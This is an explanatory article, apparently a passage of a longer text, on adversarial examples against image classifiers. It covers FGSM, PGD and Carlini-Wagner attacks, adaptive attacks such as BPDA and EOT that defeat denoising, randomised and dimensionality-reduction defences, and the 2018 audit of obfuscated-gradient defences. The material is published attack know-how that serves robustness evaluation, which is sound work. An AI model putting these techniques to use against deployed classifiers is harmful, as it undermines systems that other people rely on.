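# Hardening vision models with dimensionality reduction, input denoising and dropout, and how these defences fare against adaptive attacks

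## Adversarial examples, attackers and what hardening means

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make the classifier return a wrong label. The change is often too faint for a person to see. Hardening a classifier means altering the model, its training or the processing of its input so that such changes succeed less often, ideally without adding mistakes on ordinary pictures.

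Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a label of their choosing, and got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich". They also compared crafted changes with random noise on handwritten digits. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but 0% of the time with crafted changes about one sixteenth as large. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Some of the crafted digits also caused errors in networks that weren't used to make them, a property researchers call transfer. Examples built against one small network caused errors on 20.3% of cases in another, where somewhat larger random noise caused none.

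A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, so a model that resists them resists targeted ones too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this is why people who propose a defence usually report untargeted results.

### Datasets, norms and budgets

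Most of the evidence on defences comes from three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which a network such as Inception v3 takes as input at 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. MNIST is the easiest of the three, and results on it can mislead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found defences that forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes to MNIST digits, while on CIFAR-10 the changes in successful attacks remained invisible.

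A claim about "slight" changes needs a measure. Call the original image x, the altered image x′ and the difference between them δ, with every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two measures, or norms, dominate the field:

- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value.

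The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm a perturbation may have. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. That is the usual budget on CIFAR-10, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, traces it to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The common L2 budget on the same images is 0.5. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times that limit, so a robustness figure means little without both the norm and the size of the budget. Sensible budgets also have an upper limit because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image uniformly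 grey.

Norms only roughly approximate what people can see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also misread many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that a very robust model got wrong, so some perturbations within the budget do damage the content of the picture. Real attackers need not respect any norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded setting highly limited but defend its use because a model that fails under these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones.

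### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results into a score, w·x. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". After a perturbation the score is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

To lower the score as much as an L-infinity budget of ε allows, the attacker subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of the input's weight, so the total drop is ε·Σ|wᵢ|.

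If a CIFAR-10 image is classified using weights that all have size 0.01, and the attacker's budget is 8/255, changing one input moves the score by only about 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 inputs so that their effects add up moves it by 0.96 (leaving aside pixels that are already fully black or white), so every cat picture with a score below 0.96 is classified as a dog. If the attacker chose each sign at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is the gap between noise and attack seen on the handwritten digits.

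The total change in the output grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same, provided the weights keep their size. If a model had ten times the inputs but weights a tenth as large, its output would change no more than before. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate, and a perturbation of this kind with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

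It is less clear how far the argument applies to deep networks. Many of these networks compute functions made of very many flat pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie on different pieces, and that the attacker's direction crosses more creases than a random one. However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the network's raw score for the target label along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, because the score can change roughly linearly along a path that crosses many creases. The linear account is best treated as a useful approximation for deep networks.

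### Three attacks

Networks learn by reducing a loss, L, a number that is large when the output is wrong. The gradient of L gives the direction in which L rises fastest. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights, θ, and changes them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, and changes the picture to raise the loss for the correct label, y.

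The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear argument, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. The method is crude and takes little compute, but it often fools undefended networks. Mądry and colleagues found that, at a budget of 0.3, it cut an MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

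Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, because in a curved landscape the best direction changes along the way. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))],

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. For the L-infinity norm the projection simply clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images and reached nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments support the conjecture for the networks they tried; it is not a theorem.

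The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the question round. PGD fixes a budget and looks for the most damaging change inside it, whereas this attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds. In its L2 form it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before conversion to probabilities, and t is the label the attacker wants. The second term falls as the target's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once the target leads by κ (kappa), a margin the attacker sets. When κ is zero, the attack stops once the target label only just wins, and a larger κ produces a more confident error. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and getting the target label. The attack fails if c is too small and changes the image more than necessary if c is too large, so a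 binary search is used to find a suitable value.

Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a method that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on 100% of images against both distilled and ordinary networks, which showed that distillation had stopped the older attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

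### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguished three levels of attacker knowledge. They were testing detectors, which flag suspicious inputs, but the levels apply to any defence. A zero-knowledge attacker builds adversarial examples against the unprotected model, unaware of any defence. A limited-knowledge attacker knows which defence is in place and how it was trained, but lacks the trained parameters and the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute, builds adversarial examples against it, and relies on them transferring to the real system. A perfect-knowledge attacker, more often called a white-box attacker, knows the model's weights and the whole defence, including its trained parameters, but not the outcome of future random draws.

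Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attacker's level of knowledge. One detector in the study was an MNIST classifier with an extra, eleventh class for adversarial inputs. It caught 98.5% of the examples from the zero-knowledge attacker. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same kind of attack directly on the defended model, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

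Researchers therefore test security claims against the white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues call the zero-knowledge test a bare minimum that gives no sign of how a defence will fare later. They allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. For developers who keep their weights private, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) still recommends assuming that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send it queries.

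The strict test also has a practical basis, because resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to weaker ones, but not the reverse. Full knowledge helps only if the attacker uses it, however, and an attack designed using knowledge of the particular defence it targets is called an adaptive attack. Much of the work in designing one is getting a usable gradient through the defence. The standard tools for this are BPDA for steps that have no useful gradient and EOT for random steps.

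### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

A hardened model's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried within the budget. RobustBench's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

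Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because an image counts as safe if the attacks tried have failed on it, and a better attack may succeed.

The baseline for every other defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated against it as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

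where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's, to find weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats. With seven attack steps per batch, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, one update takes roughly eight gradient computations instead of one.

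The inner attack has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on fast gradient sign examples at large budgets resisted those examples but had no defence against PGD. The network also has to be large, as small ones trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% with ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% with the one-step method, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. RobustBench, which uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, lists the method at 44.04%. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it is expected to fall as attacks improve.

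Later work has raised these numbers considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 still scored 7.59 percentage points lower in clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. A fair comparison with a rival defence needs both clean and robust accuracy, at the same norm and perturbation budget.

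### Three hardening steps and the hope behind each

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and changes the model, so many researchers have looked for a simpler step to add before the classifier or inside it.

One defence is to reduce the dimension of the input, such as by keeping only the directions in which natural images vary most. The motivation comes from the linear example, where fewer inputs mean fewer tiny changes to add up. The discarded directions may also be the ones an attacker could use to change the image without visibly altering it.

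Input denoising uses a filter, a compression program or a trained network to clean the perturbation from an image, so that the classifier receives something close to the original. One practical advantage is that the cleaning step can be placed in front of an existing classifier. However, an adversarial perturbation resembles random noise only in being small. The attacker chooses its direction, and may choose it again to account for the filter.

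Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal units. It is normally used during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one unit, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that this does not significantly reduce vulnerability. As a defence, dropout stays on when the model makes predictions. Each prediction then comes from a different thinned network, in the hope that a perturbation computed for one will fail against the next. There is reason to doubt this, because adversarial examples can transfer even between separately trained networks, and the thinned networks share the same weights.

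## How an attacker adapts to a defence

An attack built on the classifier alone can fail against a defended system simply because a filter changes the image before it reaches the network. The attacker has then optimised the attack for the wrong function. The simplest remedy is to attack the filter and the network as one function.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

Write p for the added step and f for the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(p(x)). The chain rule of calculus then gives the gradient the attacker needs:

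∇ₓL(f(p(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = p(x).

The right-hand factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned image u. J is the table of derivatives of each cleaned pixel with respect to each original pixel, and multiplying by it gives the gradient with respect to the original image, which the attacker controls. Standard network-training software does this automatically, and PGD then runs as before.

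Suppose a defence replaces two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with their average, so that the classifier receives two equal values, u₁ and u₂. The classifier's score is 3u₁ − u₂, and an attacker wants to lower it by changing each pixel by at most ε. An attacker who ignores the defence subtracts ε from the first pixel and adds ε to the second. This would lower the score by 4ε without the defence, but averaging cancels the two changes and the score stays the same. An attacker who accounts for the averaging finds that the score equals x₁ + x₂, and subtracts ε from both pixels to lower it by 2ε. The defence therefore halves the damage, although testing it with only the first attack would suggest that it prevents the damage entirely.

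Tramèr and colleagues describe a published defence whose original test was misleading. The defence compressed each image by keeping only its largest frequency components. Its proposers built adversarial examples against the classifier alone and found that compression undid them. Every step of the compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues rewrote it in software that computes gradients and ran an existing attack on the compression and classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

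### Gradient masking

Differentiating through the whole pipeline helps an attacker only if the gradient is a good guide to the loss. Under gradient masking, the gradients mislead or stall the attack even though adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and sort it into three forms.

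Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an abrupt step such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Numerical error can also shatter gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence whose code took the logarithm of an exponential, which changes nothing mathematically but made the computed gradients unstable.

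Randomised defences produce stochastic gradients. Each gradient is computed for one random version of the system, which may never process the attacker's image again.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a cleaning step that runs a network over and over. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor per round, so the gradient can become too small or too large to use. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains. If each round increases it by half, it becomes about 600 million times larger.

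Gradient masking can show up in attack results in several ways. A single large gradient step may work better than many small ones, or random search may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Attacks that don't use the model's gradients may also beat those that do, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information. For example, a model that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its proposers' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model.

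Another symptom is accuracy that does not fall steadily as the tester raises the perturbation budget. Accuracy should reach zero once the attacker may change every pixel by the full brightness range, because the attacker can then replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks and voting, reports that one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with that budget, so the attack was clearly failing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warn that these symptoms may not reveal every case, so their absence does not prove that the gradients are sound.

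### BPDA: a stand-in gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, gets past a step that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but, on the way back, uses the gradient of a smooth stand-in, g. One round goes like this:

1. Pass the current image x through the real defence to get u = p(x), and pass u through the classifier to get the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to u in the ordinary way.
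3. Carry that gradient back to x with the derivatives of g in place of those of p.
4. Move x a small step in the resulting direction and project it back into the budget.
5. Test the new image on the real defended system. Repeat until the label changes or the steps run out.

The most common stand-in is the identity, g(x) = x. A cleaning step is supposed to return nearly the same picture, so the attacker assumes that each output pixel moves one for one with its input pixel. The third step then amounts to passing the gradient back unchanged:

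∇ₓL(f(p(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = p(x).

Take a defence that rounds a single pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The classifier keeps its correct label as long as the score, 0.6 minus the rounded value, stays positive. The pixel starts at 0.50. Every value between 0.375 and 0.625 rounds to 0.50, so the true gradient is zero and PGD stalls at once. With the identity as stand-in, the derivative of the score is −1, and the attacker raises the pixel in steps of 0.05:

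| Step | Pixel | Rounded value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The label flips at the third step. The attacker has to use the real defence for the forward pass. An attacker who used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes would have stopped at 0.60, where 0.6 − 0.60 is no longer positive, while the real system still gave the right label. In practice, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the stand-in for both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

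Rounding protects some pixels. An attacker with a budget of 0.10 could not push this pixel past 0.625. But a pixel that starts at 0.61 needs a change of just over 0.015 to cross that threshold, and rounding then turns the change into a jump of 0.25.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) can compute gradients using a function that approximates the defence's real operation more closely than the identity function does. Against thermometer encoding, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each abrupt switch from zero to one with a gradual ramp. The defence's proposers had reduced the accuracy of a model without adversarial training to 50% on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced it to 1% with half that budget. BPDA usually needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because its gradients are slightly inaccurate.

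BPDA can also help when a defence has a true gradient but that gradient is of little use for finding an attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that clean an image by compressing and reconstructing it with a neural network. One of them, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that used its own gradients, but failed against BPDA with either the identity or a U-Net (an image-to-image network) as the stand-in. Two other compressors, built to produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks.

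### Where stand-ins fail

A poor stand-in in BPDA can make a weak defence look strong. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random series of changes to an image, such as blurring, added noise, cropping and colour shifts, before classifying it. BaRT's original evaluation used BPDA, with a small neural network trained to imitate each change. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the defence and compared several ways of getting a gradient. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and 40 attack steps.

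| Gradient the attacker used | Accuracy, differentiable changes only | Accuracy, nearly full set of changes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.43% | 88.10% |
| Trained stand-ins for most changes | 65.28% | 52.32% |
| Identity for every change | 41.25% | 36.49% |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 26.06% | 25.24% |

The trained stand-ins did worse than the identity function, which returns the image unchanged. One reason is that no amount of training would have let them imitate cropping. Cropping a picture and enlarging the remainder moves parts of the image a long way. Each stand-in had six convolutional layers, which combine only nearby pixels, so each output pixel could depend only on input pixels at most 10 pixels away, in an image 224 pixels wide. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest two further causes: the stand-ins trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones during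 the attack, and the gradient had to pass through several stand-ins in a row, so a single bad one could spoil the result.

Some steps have no good stand-in. If a defence sends neighbouring pixel values to unrelated outputs, any smooth function will approximate it poorly, and the slope BPDA takes from that function will be an unreliable guide to which way to move. A failed BPDA attack is therefore ambiguous, because the defence may be robust or the stand-in may be wrong. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that people who build defences from random transformations use only differentiable ones, so that others can test them with exact gradients.

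Limited computing resources can also force an attacker to use a crude approximation. Purification with a diffusion model runs a large generative network many times to clean one picture. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that exact gradients through this process take so much time and memory that the BPDA attack treats the whole process as the identity. The attack then ignores the cleaning's effect on the gradient, which may partly explain the accuracy that remains.

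### EOT: averaging over random draws

Attackers need a different method for random defences, called expectation over transformation (EOT), which was developed for another problem. Adversarial images often stopped working when printed and photographed from a new angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this by optimising the average result over many simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors. They used EOT to 3D-print a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and recognised as a turtle in only 2.

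A defence that transforms its input at random poses the same problem, with the defender in place of the camera. If r stands for the random draw and fᵣ for the defended system under that draw, the attacker solves

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[L(fᵣ(x + δ), y)],

where E is the average over draws. The exact average is usually out of reach, so the attacker samples n draws and averages their gradients:

∇E[L(fᵣ(x + δ), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇L(fᵣᵢ(x + δ), y), for i = 1 to n.

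Averaging the gradient over n random draws divides its random error by the square root of n, so ten draws cut the error to about a third. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a free software library, includes a ready-made wrapper for expectation over transformation (EOT), so running it takes little programming.

An attacker facing a randomised defence should use new random draws at every step. One defence resized each image to a random size and padded it at a random position. When its proposers attacked it using a small, fixed set of these patterns, the classifier still got 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly right. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. When they sampled new patterns throughout, the classifier got none of the images right at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The attacker should also average over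 the draws within each step, because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, averaging the finished results of several failed attacks is unlikely to produce one that works.

Randomness still makes the attack harder, because a single perturbation has to work for many draws at once. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally calls for a larger perturbation, so a random defence could provide some real protection when the perturbation's size is limited. In their tests the attack still usually succeeded. They put each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures through 1,000 random transformations, and the classifier returned the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. But they did not hold those perturbations to a fixed size limit, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the limits that defenders use.

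Many defences are both random and hard to differentiate, so testers combine BPDA with EOT. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a diffusion-based cleaning method, tests it with 50 BPDA steps and 15 random draws per step, or 750 gradient estimates for one pass of the attack. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), BPDA and EOT with ten draws per step beat ordinary PGD on two image collections but did slightly worse on a third, so PGD alone is worth running as well.

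### The audit of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner added a third technique, reparameterisation, for cleaning steps that work by repeated optimisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step p leaves unchanged, and searches over z instead of over pixels. Since p(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can compute the gradient without going through the optimisation loop.

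Defense-GAN replaces each input with the nearest picture that a generative network can produce. Some of the generator's own pictures were adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would have let through unchanged. The actual defence found the nearest picture only approximately, which altered these examples. Because of this imperfection, a second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time.

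Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied their three techniques to the defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The slides for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* list thirteen defence papers at the conference, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and his colleagues judged that their attacks defeated six of these seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two defences were adversarial training and a closely related method, and the attacks could not reduce the robustness of either below the level its paper had claimed.

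Of the seven, one was a method for detecting adversarial examples and was not meant as a defence, and Defense-GAN's claim covered only MNIST digits. Still, all nine papers had passed peer review with claims of white-box robustness, and most of those claims failed against attacks designed for each defence. The audit covered one conference, but its techniques have become standard, and Tramèr and colleagues needed no fundamentally new ones when they later defeated thirteen more defences.

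### One try or many

Against a fixed classifier an adversarial image either works or doesn't. Against a random one it works with some probability, and an attacker who can send it again may need only one success. If an image fools each independent draw with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n submissions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.2, a single submission succeeds one time in five. Ten submissions succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

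Average single-try accuracy doesn't show how much an attacker gains by resubmitting an image. If a test reports 80% accuracy under attack, a fifth of the images may fool the system every time and the rest never, in which case resubmitting them gains nothing. But if each image fools the system a fifth of the time, the system will classify only about 11% of images correctly on all ten of ten tries.

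The attacker may not need a perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted unaltered test images to a randomised classifier, which got the same image wrong 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting an image twenty times gives a 64% chance of at least one mistake. The defender can make the predictions more stable by averaging over more random draws, but this slows classification.

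Published results use different standards for judging attacks on random defences. Sitawarin and colleagues built each adversarial image once, classified it ten times with new randomness and reported the average accuracy. They did not evaluate the case where one error in several trials counts as success, but noted that it may be more realistic in some settings and would need a different attack from EOT. For several random defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a standard that favours the defender, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. An image with a 20% chance of fooling the classifier on each trial (q = 0.2) would meet that standard about once in ten million attempts. The right standard depends on whether the attacker can retry, which is often possible when uploading pictures to a website but not when the attacker gets only one pass in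 front of a camera.

### Choosing the loss

Even with a sound gradient, the attacker has to choose what to maximise. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log(p_y), where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Networks produce these probabilities from raw scores, or logits, z, through the softmax formula:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(zᵢ).

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's logit is −(1 − p_y). When the network gives the correct label a probability p_y extremely close to 1, the derivative is almost 0. If the correct logit leads all the others by 200, the derivative is around 10⁻⁸⁶, which is far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can hold, so it is stored as zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can work with a tiny value but not with zero.

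A loss built on the logits avoids the problem. The attacker maximises

max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} − z_y,

the margin by which the best wrong label beats the correct one. Its derivative is −1 for the correct logit and +1 for the best wrong one, however confident the network is. The Carlini-Wagner attack already worked with logits, and the choice matters in practice. Tramèr and colleagues met a defence whose top logit sat near 0 and the rest near −200. Standard attacks had left it 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a loss matched to its own decision rule left less than 0.5%. Cross-entropy was also the loss in use when the ballot-reading attack stalled at 16% accuracy.

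The strength of an attack on a random defence also depends on whether the attacker averages over random draws before or after computing the loss. Plain EOT computes a loss for each draw and then averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the options against their own carefully tuned random-transformation defence. Because that defence averages its predicted probabilities over many draws before picking the most likely label, it makes sense for the attacker to average first too. Averaging separate losses gave the weakest attack at every setting they tried, and computing the loss on averaged logits gave the strongest. They attribute the difference to variance, because gradients from separate losses vary more from draw to draw, which slows the search.

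The full attack combined the logit loss with a momentum method, which carries part of each step over into the next, and a change to how the gradient passes back through the network. It reduced the defence's accuracy on Imagenette to 6.34%, compared with 70.79% under plain EOT. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes together reduced it to 51%. On CIFAR-10 the drop was much smaller, from 33.83% to 29.91%.

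An attacker's loss can also leave out part of what the defence checks. If the system also rejects suspicious images, an attack that maximises only the classification error may produce images that the detector catches easily, and EOT won't fix that. The attacker has to include the detector in the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat a detector based on dropout.

### Attacking without the defence's gradients

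When gradients through the defence are useless, the attacker can build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they transfer. This is easy, but the attack is weak. Two networks with the same architecture can develop different internal representations if they start training from different random weights, and the perturbation often has to be much larger than in a direct attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robustness below about 50%. Transfer works best when the attacker can turn the target into a nearly identical model that is easier to attack, as BPDA in a sense does.

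Query-based attacks work on the real system and need only its outputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate a slope by comparing the scores of two nearby inputs. In the rounding example, inputs of 0.49 and 0.51 get the same score. Inputs of 0.35 and 0.65 get scores of 0.35 and −0.15, a slope of about −1.7, from which the attacker correctly concludes that the pixel should be raised. The two inputs must be far enough apart to reach past the flat stretch. Estimating the slope one value at a time for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries per step, so practical attacks change many pixels at once in random directions and accept a noisier estimate.

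Looking beyond the immediate neighbourhood also defeated k-Winners-Take-All, a defence designed to destroy gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The loss becomes a jumble of small plateaus, and changing the input by less than 0.1% is enough to jump between them. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which took about two million evaluations per image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0% for a normally trained model and 0.16% for an adversarially trained one, whereas the paper that introduced the defence had claimed 13.1% and 50.0%.

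If the system returns only a label, an attacker can still use a decision-based attack. One kind starts from an image that the system already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong. Given enough queries, these attacks can match gradient-based ones, but they fare poorly against randomised defences because any single answer may be due to chance.

Averaging repeated answers reduces that noise, but it cannot correct outputs that are consistently wrong. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) therefore proposes a defence that adds a fixed bias to the outputs a querying attacker receives. The defence kept its performance against an averaging attack and one other adaptive attack, though the paper states that this comparison does not prove the bias was the cause. An attacker who holds the model's weights could ignore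 the altered outputs and compute gradients from the original scores.

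## Reducing the dimension of the input

An MNIST image is a list of 784 pixel values, but they don't vary independently. Neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together, and the corners are almost always black, so a much shorter list of numbers can capture most of the differences between images.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find such a list. It subtracts the average training image from every image and looks for the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. This direction is the first principal component. The next component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and the procedure continues until there are as many components as pixels. If the columns of a matrix X hold the centred training images, the components are the columns of U in

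XXᵀ = UΛUᵀ.

The diagonal entries of Λ, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, are proportional to the variance along each component. The first few components hold most of the variance. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 86 components hold 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 hold 95%. For CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 components hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%.

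Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) used PCA as a defence in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. The defender computes the components from the training images, replaces each image with its coordinates along the top k components, and trains a new classifier on these coordinates. The defender then projects every later input the same way before classifying it.

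The first layer of most classifiers already multiplies the input by a matrix, so it could learn to ignore any direction without a separate projection. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that the projection is still useful because ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, not robustness. The classifier will keep using a direction that adds a little accuracy, however much it helps an attacker, unless the defender removes it.

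### Small variation, large weights

The case for removing low-variance components is easiest to follow in a linear classifier with score w·x + b. When x is written in terms of its components, component i typically contributes its weight times its standard deviation, |wᵢ|·√λᵢ, to the score. A component that varies little therefore needs a large weight to influence the result, and equal influence for all components would require weights proportional to 1/√λᵢ. An attacker whose change to the input is limited in L2 norm puts most of that change where the weights are largest, which tends to be in directions where natural images hardly differ.

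Bhagoji and colleagues checked this on a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places flat boundaries as far as possible from the training examples. On MNIST, many of the components with very low variance had large weights. The first component was an exception. It had the largest variance and the largest weight, because it lines up closely with the difference between the class averages. When they trained the SVM on projected images, the link between low variance and large weights mostly disappeared.

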